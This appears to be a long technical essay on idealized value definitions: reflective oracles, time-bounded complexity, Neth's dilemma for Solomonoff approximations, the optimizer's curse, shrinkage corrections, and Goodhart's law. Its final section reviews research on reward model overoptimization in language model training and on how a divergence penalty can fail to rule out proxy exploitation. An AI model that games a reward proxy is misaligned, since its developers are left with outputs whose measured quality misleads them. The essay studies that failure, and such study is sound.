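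The first proof that reflective oracles exist used the axiom of choice and gave no way to find one. Leike and colleagues find one in the limit by searching a tree. They number all possible questions, and each node at level k contains provisional answers to the first k questions, given as probabilities in multiples of 2⁻ᵏ. The search runs the programs concerned for k steps and checks whether what they do already contradicts these answers. If it doesn't, the search moves to the next level, where it refines the answers and adds an answer to the next question. If every extension of a node fails, the search backtracks.

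Each level has only finitely many nodes, and rounding the answers of a real reflective oracle gives a path that never fails. The search therefore settles at every level, though a branch that will fail can take a long time to do so. No program can compute a reflective oracle outright. If one could, the contrary machine could compute the oracle's answer about itself instead of querying the oracle, and then reliably do the opposite.

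Reflective oracles can't solve the halting problem, and they aren't unique. For a program that never halts, one oracle may treat the output as 1 and another as 0. Wyeth and colleagues describe the oracle as selecting a commonly known fixed point of the players' beliefs about one another. If value is defined as what two people would agree on, the designer's choice of oracle could affect which agreement counts as theirs when several are self-consistent.

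In return, players can hold consistent beliefs about one another. Each player has a prior that includes every strategy using the oracle and can choose the best strategy given that prior, and the other players' priors include that best strategy too. Economists call this a grain of truth, and before 2016 researchers knew only small toy examples of it. Wyeth and colleagues say that the 2016 paper didn't state or prove the result quite correctly for the original setting, in which Bayesian players repeat a known game. They supply the missing proof and show that play comes close to an approximate Nash equilibrium, where no player can gain much by changing strategy alone.

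One example is matching pennies, where two players each show one side of a coin and one of them wins if the sides match. Players who care mainly about the current round eventually show each side about half the time. A player who maximizes expected reward randomizes only if both sides have exactly the same expected value, and such ties would normally be rare. Wyeth and colleagues explain that the oracle can create these ties because its treatment of programs that never halt affects the players' beliefs.

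*Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* uses reflective oracles for agents that also predict their own actions. When such an agent plays a prisoner's dilemma against an exact copy of itself, it treats its own choice as evidence about the copy's choice and may cooperate, whereas under the standard analysis it should defect. The oracle makes the agents' predictions about each other consistent, but the designer still has to decide what an agent may infer from its own choice.

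### A time limit on explanations

June Ku thought that some finite approximation could replace Kolmogorov complexity in her procedure for finding out what a brain believes and wants. *A Dilemma for Solomonoff Prediction* (Neth, 2022) describes a common approximation, which is to stop searching for short programs after a fixed time and use the shortest one found so far. If each program gets at most T steps, the result is computable, because we only have to run the programs that are no longer than a plain description of the object. The calculation is still far too slow to run in practice, since a million-bit brain description would require trying about 2 to the power of a million programs.

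The time limit is a new parameter, and it can decide what a person is said to want. Suppose Ann turns down most invitations. One explanation is that she prefers to be alone. Another is that she would like company, but before each decision she imagines dozens of conversations going badly. Suppose the shortest programs based on these explanations have the following lengths and running times:

| Explanation | Program length | Running time |
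|---|---|---|
| Prefers to be alone | 700,000 bits | 10⁹ steps |
| Wants company but fears it will go badly | 690,000 bits | 10¹³ steps |

The second program is shorter, but it is slower because it has to run all the imagined conversations. With a limit of 10¹² steps, the result is that Ann wants to be alone, but with a limit of 10¹⁴, it is that she wants company. A still shorter and slower program could reverse the result again at a higher limit. No computable rule for setting the step limit T gives the true complexity of every object, for the same reason that no computable deadline works for an uncomputable function.

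Leonid Levin proposed a measure that has no cutoff. It is a program's length in bits plus the base-2 logarithm of its running time, so doubling the time adds one bit. The first explanation then scores about 700,030 and the second about 690,043. The lower score wins, so the procedure's result is that Ann wants company. But one bit per doubling is also a choice. At 1,000 bits per doubling, the scores are about 730,000 and 733,000, and the result is that she wants to be alone.

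Someone could defend a time limit on its merits, because Ku is looking for an algorithm that the brain implements, and an explanation that needs vastly more steps than the brain has time for is a poor candidate. A limit might then improve on the original definition, which ignores running time. We would still have to decide how many program steps correspond to one event in the brain, and it would be odd if Ann's desires depended on the exact number.

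### Should an ideal have to be approximable?

Leike and Hutter's requirement that an ideal agent be limit-computable would settle many of these choices in favor of the new definition. A good argument for the requirement is that results at one level of the arithmetical hierarchy often fail at another, so something may be possible for agents with a powerful oracle but impossible for anything that a program can approximate. For instance, the first existence proof for reflective oracles left it unclear whether the result had any bearing on what machines can do, and the limit-computable construction made the connection clearer.

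One objection is that limit-computability is an arbitrary cutoff. A program that halts with the right answer is clearly useful. A limit-computable answer is right only after we have waited long enough, and nobody knows how long that is. At the next level of uncomputability, we need two sufficiently large numbers, and how large the second must be depends on the first. It isn't obvious why one unknown number should be acceptable and two should not. As we saw earlier, the cutoff makes no difference to a single decision, but it matters to a system that keeps revising its guesses.

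Another objection is that an ideal can be useful even if nobody approximates it. People who play matching pennies don't search a tree of partial oracles before showing a coin, but the theory may still help to explain how they can reason about each other. The objection seems right for an ideal meant to explain something, but an idealized value definition is usually meant to be a goal that an AI pursues, so it matters much more whether the AI's guesses ever approach it.

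The same question arises for utility functions in general. Suppose something good will happen if a running machine ever halts. It seems reasonable to want this, but the resulting utility is only lower semicomputable, meaning that it can be approximated by guesses that never fall. If halting can also bring harm, the guesses may need to fall too, so limit-computability, which allows guesses to move in both directions as long as they converge, is the more natural requirement.

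A defender of computable utilities could answer that we should separate how good an outcome is from how to bring it about. A Go player can easily tell who has won a finished game, but often can't tell which move wins. On this view, the value of outcomes is computable, and the hard part is predicting which outcome an action leads to.

This works well for outcomes that we can observe at some point, but less well for an outcome like "the machine never halts", which we can't observe at any stage of the run. By an extension of Rice's theorem, any computable rule that gives every program a number based only on the program's behavior must give all programs the same number. So if an agent cares about the long-run behavior of arbitrary programs, either its utility function or the predictions it needs are uncomputable.

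Limit-computability alone is also a weak requirement, because it places no constraint on the first billion guesses. We might want the guesses to be consistent with what the system can already prove, so that two programs with provably identical outputs soon get similar values. Logical inductors, which are algorithms that assign probabilities to mathematical statements and revise them over time, have properties of this kind, but these also hold only in the limit.

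### Neth's dilemma

Sven Neth argues that approximation can destroy the property that made an ideal attractive. His example is Solomonoff's prior, which favors sequences that short programs produce. A program's length depends on the universal computer, or programming language. In an ordinary language, endless zeros have a shorter program than ten zeros followed by endless ones, but in a contrived language the reverse can be true. After ten zeros, the two resulting priors may make opposite predictions.

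Defenders reply that the difference disappears as evidence accumulates. Translating programs from one language to another adds at most a fixed number of bits, so each Solomonoff prior gives every finite sequence at least a fixed fraction of the probability that any other gives it. Once we normalize the priors into true probability distributions, they therefore give probability zero to the same events. By a theorem of David Blackwell and Lester Dubins, the predictions of two such priors almost surely converge as we update both on the same data. When critics object that the prior is uncomputable, defenders answer that we can use computable approximations.

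Neth argues that these two replies don't fit together:

1. An approximation that somebody can use to make decisions has to be a computable probability distribution.
2. Hilary Putnam proved in 1963 that every computable probability distribution gives probability zero to some computable sequence. A program can always produce the bit that the distribution considers less likely.
3. Two approximations may rule out different sequences, so that one gives positive probability to a sequence that the other gives zero.
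4. The theorem of Blackwell and Dubins then doesn't apply. By a later result of Michael Nielsen and Rush Stewart, one of the two priors gives positive probability to their moving toward maximal disagreement as they learn from the same evidence.

For example, suppose one prior treats every bit as a fair coin toss, while another is split evenly between a fair coin and the hypothesis that every bit is zero. After ten zeros, the first prior still gives the next zero a probability of 50%, while the second gives it about 99.95%. If the zeros continue forever, the two priors' predictions never agree, and the second prior gave the all-zeros sequence a probability of one half from the start.

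Neth concludes that a defender has to choose between exact priors, which converge with one another but which nobody can use, and usable approximations, which may disagree forever. With the approximations, the choice of language and the method of approximation may therefore always matter.

One reply is to accept only approximations that rule out the same sequences. To achieve this, each approximation could give positive weight to every hypothesis that a program can evaluate within a shared, computable time limit. Any two approximations would then give probability zero to the same events, so they would almost surely converge. Neth objects that such proposals assume something about the world beyond computability, which Solomonoff's prior was designed to avoid. This is true, but many people who would never accept an arbitrary choice of language may accept the assumption that the world's patterns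 aren't too slow to compute.

An anonymous referee suggested that a person might instead adopt the uncomputable prior itself and use the approximations only to calculate and report her probabilities. Neth grants that this would avoid the problem but doubts that it is possible because, plausibly, a physical agent can represent and act on only a computable prior. He also points out that people who regard the choice of a prior as subjective face no dilemma, since they never expected guaranteed agreement.

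The referee's suggestion is more plausible if we distinguish two ways of improving a prediction. If the evidence is fixed and computing time increases, all methods that converge to the same Solomonoff prior converge to the same prediction. If the calculation is exact and the evidence increases, the predictions of priors based on different languages almost surely converge too. A real system gets more time and more evidence together. If a computable schedule fixes how long it computes after each observation, and the results are proper probabilities, its predictions form a single computable prior, to which Putnam's argument applies. The exact prior can still be the system's target, but on some computable sequences the system's predictions never become reliable.

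The dilemma carries over to definitions of value that use Kolmogorov complexity, and the defense from accumulating evidence is weaker there. Ku's procedure compresses the causal transition function of a particular brain. If the model of the brain is finite, so is this function, and there may be no endless supply of further data to outweigh the choice of language. Suppose translating between two languages can add up to 20,000 bits to a program, while the explanations of Ann's behavior differ by only 10,000 bits. The shortest explanation may then point to solitude in one language and company in the other. Unlimited computing time wouldn't remove this disagreement, because the exact answers may themselves differ between languages.

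## Why does choosing the highest estimate favor overestimated options?

Under any definition of value, a bounded system has to choose between options using estimates that are partly wrong. As we saw, the regret from picking the highest estimate is worst when the system overestimates its pick and underestimates the best option. We should expect the system to overestimate its pick, because an option is more likely to have the highest estimate if that estimate is too high.

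*The Optimizer's Curse* (Smith and Winkler, 2006) named this effect. The paper is about decision analysis, where analysts estimate the value of each option and recommend the one with the highest estimate. It defines an option's true value as what the analysts would calculate with unlimited time, money and computing power. A real study might cost $50,000, while the full calculation would cost millions. An estimate is unbiased if its errors average out to zero, whatever the true values are. Smith and Winkler show that even if every estimate is unbiased, the estimate for the chosen option is too high on average.

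Others had noticed the effect earlier. In 1974 K. C. Brown published a note on why firms' revenue estimates for investment projects seem biased, and in 1984 Harrison and March wrote about "postdecision surprise", the difference between what a decision brings and what the decision maker expected. A closely related effect in auctions is called the winner's curse. For example, the company that wins an auction for drilling rights has probably overestimated how much oil is there.

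The proof takes two steps, and Ben-Haim (2019), in *Lecture Notes on the Optimizer’s Curse*, sets it out compactly. As before, let v stand for true values and g for estimates, let b be the truly best option, and let c be the one with the highest estimate. Then

g(c) − v(c) ≥ g(c) − v(b) ≥ g(b) − v(b).

The first inequality holds because b is truly at least as good as c, and the second because c has the highest estimate. If the estimates are unbiased, the right-hand side averages zero, so the disappointment on the left-hand side averages at least zero. It averages more than zero if there is any chance that some other option's estimate will exceed b's. The proof doesn't assume that the errors are independent, equally large or normally distributed.

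### How large the disappointment is

In Smith and Winkler's simplest example, three options each have a true value of 0, and the estimates have independent, normally distributed errors with a standard deviation of 1. Each estimate is as likely to be below 0 as above it. But the highest of the three is below 0 only if all of them are, which has probability 1/8. The highest estimate averages 0.85, so the expected disappointment is also 0.85.

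The overestimation gets worse with more options. If F(x) is the probability that a single estimate is at most x, then the probability that all n independent estimates are at most x is F(x)ⁿ, from which the average of the highest estimate can be calculated.

| Number of equally good options | 1 | 2 | 3 | 10 | 100 | 1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Expected disappointment, in standard deviations of the error | 0 | 0.56 | 0.85 | 1.54 | 2.51 | 3.24 |

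Each tenfold increase in the number of options adds less to the expected disappointment. Going from 10 options to 100 adds about one standard deviation, and going from 100 to 1,000 adds about 0.7. Even with a million options, the expected disappointment is only about 4.9 standard deviations. The growth is this slow because the errors are normally distributed, which makes very large errors extremely rare. Heavier-tailed errors can make the disappointment grow much faster.

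Errors that the options share do less harm than independent errors. Suppose two options are equally good, and each estimate is either 10 too high or 10 too low, with equal probability. If the errors are independent, at least one estimate is too high three times out of four, and the expected disappointment is 5. If both estimates always have the same error, the expected disappointment is 0. Smith and Winkler mention an oil company that compares several ways to develop the same field. All its estimates rely on one guess about how much oil the field holds, so a mistake in that guess tends to raise or lower them together. Errors that tend to go in opposite directions do more harm than independent errors. If one estimate is always too high when the other is too low, the expected disappointment is 10.

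### Disappointment compared with regret

A simple identity connects disappointment with regret:

g(c) − v(c) = [g(c) − v(b)] + [v(b) − v(c)].

The left-hand side is disappointment, the first bracket is how much the highest estimate exceeds the true value of the best option, and the last bracket is regret. By the proof above, the first bracket averages at least zero when the estimates are unbiased, so expected regret is never larger than expected disappointment. *Valuing Winners* (Berman, Zhang and Zhao, 2026) uses the same identity to analyze experiments that compare several treatments.

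Regret can be much smaller than expected disappointment. When three options are all worth 0, the expected disappointment is 0.85 but the regret is always 0, because the chooser can't pick a wrong option. Smith and Winkler also give a version of this example in which the true values are −Δ, 0 and Δ. The expected disappointments they first printed were far too low, and their *Correction to: "The Optimizer's Curse"* (2007) replaced them.

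| Separation Δ | Expected disappointment as first printed | Corrected | Probability of choosing the best option |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.85 | 0.85 | 33% |
| 0.4 | 0.51 | 0.78 | 50% |
| 1 | 0.22 | 0.54 | 73% |
| 2 | 0.05 | 0.21 | 92% |
| 3 | 0.00 | 0.07 | 98% |

The correction attributes the wrong figures to an error in the simulation but doesn't describe the error. The original simulation probably compared the highest estimate with the true value of the best option instead of the true value of the chosen one. By the identity, this mistake would lower the disappointment by the expected regret, which is about 0.32 at a separation of 1. Subtracting that from the corrected disappointment of 0.54 gives 0.22, the number first printed.

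As the options differ more in value, disappointment falls steadily, while regret first rises and then falls. Regret is zero when all options are equally good, and it is small again when they differ so much that the chooser rarely picks the wrong one.

Gelman (2026), in *The optimizer's curse*, stresses that the curse is an overly optimistic estimate and that the decision itself may still be fine. If we know nothing beforehand that distinguishes the options, and their errors all follow the same normal distribution, the option with the highest estimate also has the highest expected true value, so a firm in this position should keep its choice but lower its forecast.

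Some ways of removing the disappointment even increase regret. One is to split the data in half, choose a winner with the first half and estimate its value from the second. The errors in the second half didn't affect the choice, so they don't favor the winner. But the choice now relies on half as much evidence. Suppose two treatments differ by half a standard deviation of individual outcomes, and twenty people receive each. By Berman and colleagues' formula, splitting the data raises the probability of choosing the worse treatment from about 6% to 13%. In their simulations, choosing the highest average gave the lowest regret whenever the treatments differed. However, their main simulations give both treatments equally many people and equally variable outcomes. Both averages are then equally precise, which is the case most favorable to that rule.

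Overestimation can also cause regret earlier, when a system decides whether to enter a situation where it will have to choose later. Gelman describes a decision tree in which we pick the better-looking option at each branch and then use the estimates of those options to value the whole tree, which gives a value that is too high on average. Suppose a system can take a sure 0.5 or continue to a branch with the three options that are all worth 0. If it values the branch by the highest of the three estimates, it gives up the sure 0.5 about two times in three and gets nothing. Adding more worthless options makes this mistake more likely.

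### When the errors differ in size

The estimate for the sure 0.5 has no error, while the estimates for the three options in the branch have large errors. Whenever errors differ in size like this, choosing the highest estimate tends to favor the noisier options, which lowers the true value obtained as well as causing disappointment.

Suppose a town has twenty plans for flood protection. The true values of all twenty come from the same normal distribution, with a mean of 100 and a standard deviation of 30. Ten of the plans resemble projects that engineers have built before, and the errors in their estimates have a standard deviation of 10. The other ten are novel, and the errors in their estimates have a standard deviation of 40.

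The estimates for the familiar plans have a variance of 30² + 10² = 1,000, or a standard deviation of about 32. The highest of ten estimates averages 1.54 standard deviations above the mean, so the highest estimate for a familiar plan averages about 149. The estimates for the novel plans have a variance of 30² + 40² = 2,500, or a standard deviation of 50, so the highest averages about 177. The town will therefore usually pick a novel plan.

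But most of the variation among the estimates of novel plans is error. True differences account for 900 of the variance of 2,500, so on average only 36% of the leading plan's estimated advantage over the mean is real. A novel plan with an estimate of 177 has an expected true value of about 100 + 0.36 × 77 ≈ 128. For the familiar plans the share is 900/1,000, or 90%, so a plan with an estimate of 149 has an expected true value of about 144. In this case the town would do about 16 better on average if it ignored all the novel plans.

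### Shrinking the estimates

The calculation we just did is the correction that Smith and Winkler recommend. Before choosing, the system combines each estimate g with a prior, which is a probability distribution for the true value before anyone has studied the option. If both the prior and the errors are normal, Bayes' rule gives the corrected estimate

ĝ = m + w(g − m), where w = τ²/(τ² + σ²).

Here m is the mean of the prior, τ² is its variance, and σ² is the variance of the error. The weight w is the prior variance divided by the total variance. As the error variance grows, w falls from near 1, where the estimate hardly changes, to near 0, where the estimate shrinks almost to the prior mean. In the town's case, w is 0.9 for familiar plans and 0.36 for novel ones, and the correction reverses the ranking of the two leading plans.

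If all the options have the same prior and error variance, they also have the same w, so the correction keeps their estimates in the same order. It lowers the forecast for the chosen option but doesn't change which option is chosen.

Choosing the highest corrected estimate does not bring the problem back, although a reader of *The Optimizer's Curse and How to Beat It* (Muehlhauser 2011) objected that it would, because correction only produces a new batch of estimates. The objection would hold if the corrected estimates were unbiased in the same sense as the originals. An original estimate is unbiased given the true values, meaning that if we fixed an option's true value and repeated the study many times, the errors would average out. A corrected estimate is the expected true value given all the estimates we have. Among all the cases where the studies produce exactly these figures, each option's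 corrected estimate is therefore right on average. The choice depends only on the figures, so this is also true of the chosen option, and the expected disappointment is zero. The option with the highest corrected estimate also has the highest expected true value, so no other rule that uses the same information has a lower expected regret.

All this assumes that the system has the right prior and knows how large the errors are. Ben-Haim asks where these probability distributions come from, and the town's choice depends on them. If the true values of novel plans have a standard deviation of 60, the correct weight is 3,600/5,200, or about 0.69. The novel plan with an estimate of 177 then has an expected value of about 153, and the town should have picked it after all. If the town has the right prior but wrongly believes that the errors for novel plans are as small as for familiar ones, it lowers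 the estimate of 177 only to 169 and makes the same mistake as before. The error size is especially hard to know when the estimate comes from a calculation that is still running and has no known convergence rate.

### Learning the prior from earlier experiments

A chooser who has many similar options can estimate the prior from the data, an approach called empirical Bayes. The estimates vary because of both true differences and errors, so if we know the error variance, we can subtract it from the variance of the estimates to estimate the variance of the true values. Berman and colleagues tested a version that shrinks every estimate toward the average of all of them. Based on simulations modeled on a commercial platform for online experiments, they recommend it for keeping the squared error of the winner's estimate low. They also warn that the estimated prior variance is unreliable when there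 are few options, and that if one option really is far better than the rest, the method shrinks its estimate too much.

Companies that run online experiments have plenty of data to learn from. In a typical experiment, a company gives a changed version of a product to a random group of users and compares their behavior with everyone else's. It then launches the changes that appear to help and overestimates their effects for the reasons above. Researchers at Meta proposed a correction called Bayesian Hybrid Shrinkage in a short paper, *Breaking the Winner's Curse with Bayesian Hybrid Shrinkage* (Mudd, Friedberg and colleagues, 2025), followed by a longer one with the same title (Mudd, Zaidi and colleagues, 2026).

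The hybrid method estimates a prior variance τ² from past experiments and sets the prior mean to zero, since most product changes have small effects. Using this same prior for every experiment is what the papers call global shrinkage. The hybrid method adds a local factor that adjusts the prior variance to each experiment's result, replacing τ² with (x² + τ²)/4 for an observed effect x. A large observed effect therefore gets a wide prior and shrinks little. Suppose τ² and the error variance are both 1. Global shrinkage halves every effect, so it turns 1 into 0.5 and 10 into 5. Hybrid shrinkage turns 1 into about 0.33 and 10 into about 9.6.

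Mudd and colleagues compared both methods with the raw estimates in simulations where they knew the true effects. When the prior was correct, global shrinkage had no bias among the selected experiments, and no method did better. The hybrid method's advantage appeared when the prior was wrong. If the true effects had a mean well above zero, global shrinkage lowered the estimates too much. If the true effects were heavy-tailed, so that a few changes had very large effects, global shrinkage could do even worse than the raw estimates, while the hybrid method still did better than both. However, when the simulated company selected experiments on two correlated measures and analyzed only one, the hybrid method had less bias than global shrinkage at high correlations but a larger mean squared error.

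They also tested the methods on 167 real experiments that Meta had repeated with new groups of users. The average absolute difference from the repeated result, multiplied by 1,000, was 1.280 for the raw estimates, 1.121 for global shrinkage and 1.012 for hybrid shrinkage. The hybrid method therefore reduced the error by about a fifth. The repeated results also contain errors that no correction could have predicted, so the error in estimating the true effects may have fallen by more than a fifth. The 90% uncertainty intervals are weaker evidence for shrinkage, because the raw intervals didn't need fixing. In the 2025 paper, their coverage was 92%, compared with 91% for both kinds of shrinkage.

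A good prior does not correct for every kind of selection. Suppose a company tests a different change in each experiment, the true effects follow the prior, and the company launches the changes that get good results. Mudd and colleagues prove that a Bayesian needs no further adjustment in this case. But suppose the company instead tests one change ten times and reports only the tests that went well. The change has the same true effect each time, so the reported tests differ from the others only in their errors. An analyst who treats each reported test as an ordinary measurement will overestimate the effect, even with the right prior. To avoid this, the analyst has to include the unreported tests or model how the company selected the reported ones.

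The local factor also relies on the assumption that extreme estimates mostly reflect real effects. It hardly reduces them because the model assumes that errors are normally distributed and that a few product changes can have very large effects. But a faulty program that counted every sale in the test group twice would also produce an enormous estimate, and the hybrid method would hardly reduce that estimate either.

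## When does stronger optimization lower the true value?

The highest estimate is usually too high, but searching for it can still help. If all options have the same prior and normally distributed errors of the same size, a system that searches through more of them gets more true value on average, though less than it estimated. Under other conditions, searching harder lowers the true value.

Goodhart's law is the general name for this. The economist Charles Goodhart observed in 1975 that statistical regularities tend to break down once people use them for control, and the popular version is "When a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure." David Manheim and Scott Garrabrant distinguished four mechanisms behind the law, which *Embedded Agency* (Demski and Garrabrant, 2019) summarizes. The regressional mechanism is the optimizer's curse: the proxy is imperfectly correlated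 with the goal, so selecting for a high proxy value partly selects for error. In the extremal mechanism, strong optimization reaches options very different from those where the proxy and goal were correlated. In the causal mechanism, raising the proxy doesn't advance the goal, just as carrying an umbrella doesn't make it rain. In the adversarial mechanism, other agents manipulate the proxy. Demski and Garrabrant expect the regressional mechanism to appear first as optimization gets stronger, so the others may still appear after it has been corrected.

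### Raising the threshold

Let V be an option's true value, X the error, and U = V + X the proxy. Suppose a system picks at random among the options whose proxy is at least t. We want to know how the average true value of its picks, E[V | U ≥ t], changes as t rises.

If the error is independent of the true value, an option worth v passes with probability P(X ≥ t − v). The result depends on how much more likely good options are to pass than bad ones. The table shows, for three kinds of error, how many times more likely an option worth 2 is to pass than an option worth 0.

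| Error | t = 4 | t = 6 | t = 20 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Normal, standard deviation 1 | 718 | 32,000 | about 10¹⁶ |
| Exponential, P(X > x) = e⁻ˣ | 7.4 | 7.4 | 7.4 |
| Power law, P(X > x) = x⁻³ | 8 | 3.4 | 1.4 |

With normal errors, raising the threshold increasingly favors good options. With exponential errors, their advantage stays the same, so the average true value levels off. With power-law errors, their advantage disappears, because an error of 20 is hardly rarer than an error of 18.

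A distribution has a heavy tail if the probability of exceeding x eventually falls more slowly than e⁻ᶜˣ for every positive c. Otherwise its tail is light. Power laws are heavy-tailed, while normal and exponential distributions are light-tailed.

Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024), in *Catastrophic Goodhart*, prove two general results about independent errors. If the error's tail is thinner than any exponential and V has no upper limit, the average true value grows without limit as t rises. If the error has a heavy tail (in a slightly stronger sense) and V's tail is sufficiently lighter, the average true value returns to E[V], the average from choosing at random.

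If the error X is independent of the true value v, options whose estimated value reaches a threshold t have an expected true value at least as high as the average over all options. This is because the probability that an option passes, P(X ≥ t − v), never decreases as v increases. A high threshold can still give a lower expected true value than a moderate one.

### A proxy with a correlation of 0.99

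El-Mhamdi and Hoang (2024), in *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment*, study how selective a chooser can be before this harm begins. In their main case, the true value is equally likely to be anywhere between 0 and 1, and the error is independent and follows a power law. They suggest not selecting a smaller share of the candidates than

√(1/ρ² − 1),

where ρ is the correlation between proxy and true value before selection. This is the ratio of the error's standard deviation to that of the true value. For ρ = 0.99 it gives about 14%. To select the top 1% safely, the correlation would have to be about 0.99995.

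These figures are rough, and too strict for the case they come from. The paper's formulas multiply the spread of the error by √12, but a uniform value between 0 and 1 has a variance of 1/12, so they should divide by √12. Here are the averages with that change, for a correlation of 0.99 and an error whose probability density falls as x⁻³·⁵:

| Share selected | 100% | 14% | 3.5% | 1% | 0.1% | 0.01% |
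|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average true value | 0.50 | 0.93 | 0.97 | 0.94 | 0.83 | 0.67 |

Selecting about the top 3.5% of candidates by proxy score gives the highest true value, so the decline begins at stronger selection than the rule suggests. Selecting the top 0.01% is no better than selecting the top two thirds. An ordinary check of the proxy on random candidates would not reveal this decline, because it would show a correlation of 0.99 with true value.

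The turning point also depends on how the true values are distributed. If they follow a power law too, and the error's tail is thinner than theirs, the proxy becomes very accurate among the highest-scoring candidates. If the error's tail is thicker, stronger selection eventually does harm, but the harm may begin only at much stronger selection. In one of El-Mhamdi and Hoang's examples, where the error's standard deviation is 1/256 of the true value's, the harm starts only when the system selects about one candidate in four million.

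### Errors that depend on the value

If errors depend on the true value, they can undo the benefit of selection even when they are light-tailed and average zero at every true value. In an example from a footnote by Kwa and colleagues, the true value V is normal with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. The error is normal with mean 0 and variance 4 when V lies between −1 and 1, and zero otherwise.

They state that the average true value goes to 0 as t rises, but it goes to 1. For large t, nearly all passing options come from the noisy band, since an option outside it has to be truly worth t to pass. Within the band, an option worth v is about e^(tv/4 − v²/8) times as likely to pass as one worth 0. As t grows, this factor increasingly favors options near the top edge of the band, where v = 1. So in this example, dependence limits the gain but doesn't eliminate it.

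A small change gives the intended result. If the noisy band runs only from −1 to 0, its top edge is 0, which is also the average of all options.

| Threshold t | Share that passes | Average true value |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 24% | 0.88 |
| 2 | 6% | 0.64 |
| 4 | 0.5% | −0.33 |

At a threshold of 4, the system does worse than random choice. As the threshold rises further, the average climbs slowly back toward 0. If the noisy band ran from −2 to −1 instead, the average would approach −1, and the harm would persist however high the threshold rose. A high threshold in effect selects the kind of option whose value the system estimates least accurately, regardless of how good those options are.

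El-Mhamdi and Hoang show that the average true value can fall toward minus infinity as selection gets stronger. This happens in their worst case, where the error has mean zero and the same variance at every true value, but its tail is slightly thicker where the true value is lower.

El-Mhamdi and Hoang also simulate a less artificial case, a system that recommends content to a user whose tastes shift toward whatever she has already seen. The proxy is the user's satisfaction as calculated by a model that is correct except for one number, which makes her tastes look more stable than they are. Across 100,000 settings of the recommender, the proxy and true satisfaction have a correlation of 0.8. The setting with the highest proxy, 61,099, has a true satisfaction of only 986, while the best setting reaches 56,539. They don't claim that this toy model is strong evidence about real recommenders.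 But the proxy's errors come from a wrong assumption rather than random noise, as many real errors probably do.

### Benign, weak and strong

Majka and El-Mhamdi (2025), in *The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law. An independence-free and paradigm-agnostic formalisation*, drop the assumption of independence and classify the outcomes by what happens in the limit:

- Goodhart's law is benign if the correlation between proxy and true value among the selected options goes to zero, but their average true value still approaches its maximum.
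- It is weak if the average true value stays below some level short of the maximum.
- It is strong if the average true value approaches its minimum.

If the correlation stays positive and the average approaches its maximum, there is no Goodhart effect. By these definitions, independent power-law error with true values between 0 and 1 is a weak case, because the average goes to 1/2 rather than 0. El-Mhamdi and Hoang called it strong because the correlation among the top candidates becomes negative.

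The benign case occurs when V and X are jointly normal, with variances a and b and covariance c, and V varies more than X. The average true value of the selected options is then about

t(a + c)/(a + b + 2c),

which grows with t. The correlation fades only because all the selected options have nearly the same proxy value. The numerator, a + c, is the covariance of V and U, so under joint normality a proxy that is positively correlated with the true value to begin with remains useful at any threshold. This is the assumption that would make an ordinary correlation check sufficient.

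Their strong case is short enough to work through. The true value V is exponential with mean 1, so it is never negative. Given V = v, the error exceeds x with probability

exp(−v[(x/η)ᵇ⁻¹ − 1]) for x ≥ η,

where η is the smallest possible error and b sets how thick the tail is. Large errors are much more common when v is small. Write y for (x/η)ᵇ⁻¹. To find which true values go with errors above x, we multiply the density of V, which is e⁻ᵛ, by this probability and get e⁻ᵛʸ. This is the shape of an exponential distribution with mean 1/y. At a high threshold t, an option nearly always passes because of its error, since the chance that V alone is large enough is only about e⁻ᵗ. So

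E[V | U > t] ≈ (η/t)ᵇ⁻¹.

With η = 1 and b = 3, options that pass a threshold of 100 have an average true value of about 0.0001, compared with 1 for options chosen at random.

Majka and El-Mhamdi stress that the decline is faster when b is larger, that is, when the error has a lighter tail. This is true at equal thresholds, but fewer options pass a given threshold when errors are lighter-tailed. The share that passes is also about (η/t)ᵇ⁻¹, so b makes no difference when the same share of options is selected. The top 1% are worth about 0.01 on average, and the top 0.01% about 0.0001.

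### What happens with reward models

Goodhart effects are easiest to measure in the training of language models on human preferences. Developers collect human judgments about which of two answers is better and train a separate reward model to predict these judgments by scoring each answer. They then train the language model to produce answers with high scores, using the score as the proxy.

Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, avoided the cost of collecting human judgments by letting a large "gold" reward model stand in for people. It labeled 100,000 comparisons, from which they trained smaller proxy models with 3 million to 3 billion parameters. As they optimized against a proxy, the gold score first rose and then fell. They measured optimization by the KL divergence, the average logarithm of how much likelier the new model's answers have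 become than they were under the original model. With d for its square root, the gold scores fit two curves:

- d(α − βd) for generating n answers and keeping the one with the highest proxy score
- d(α − β log d) for reinforcement learning

The constants α and β depend on the proxy. The first curve peaks at d = α/(2β) and returns to the starting score at twice that distance. Gao and colleagues fitted it with up to 1,000 answers, and it correctly predicted the results for up to 60,000. Larger proxy models and more comparisons gave higher gold scores. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) found that the second curve also fits methods that train on preferences without a separate reward model. It used GPT-4's judgments to measure quality.

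The optimizer's curse alone can't produce the fall in the true score. If the true score and the error were independent and normal, the expected true score would rise with the proxy score, by the earlier shrinkage formula. Gao and colleagues conclude that either the errors have some other distribution or another of the four mechanisms is involved.

Kwa and colleagues looked for heavy tails in the scores of two open reward models, using tens of thousands of random or generated texts and a search for texts with unusually high scores. The scores were mostly close to normal, though one test was ambiguous. They therefore suspect that the fall in true value comes from dependence between that value and the error. This explanation is plausible, but the evidence is indirect because they measured the tails of the scores rather than the errors, and Gao and colleagues used different models.

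The shape of the tail affects how well a common safeguard works, a penalty on the KL divergence that keeps the new model close to the original. Suppose the original model's proxy score exceeds x with probability x⁻³, and a new model raises the share of answers scoring above a million from 10⁻¹⁸ to 10⁻⁵. The average score rises by about 15, but the divergence is only about 0.0003, because only one answer in 100,000 is affected. If those scores are nearly all error, true quality hardly changes. Kwa and colleagues prove that such models exist for every heavy-tailed proxy, however small the permitted divergence. The penalty therefore doesn't rule them out, though training may not find them.

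A more recent experiment concerns the amount of preference data. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, used a gold model with 70 billion parameters, proxies with 0.6 to 4 billion, and up to 300,000 comparisons. They found that the gain in gold score grows roughly as

√min(log M, K),

where M is the number of comparisons and K is the permitted divergence. This fit the results with an R² of 97% to 99%. Once K exceeds about log M, more optimization stops helping unless there is more data, and data helps slowly. In their theoretical model, going from 300,000 comparisons to 3 million raises the ceiling by only about 8%.

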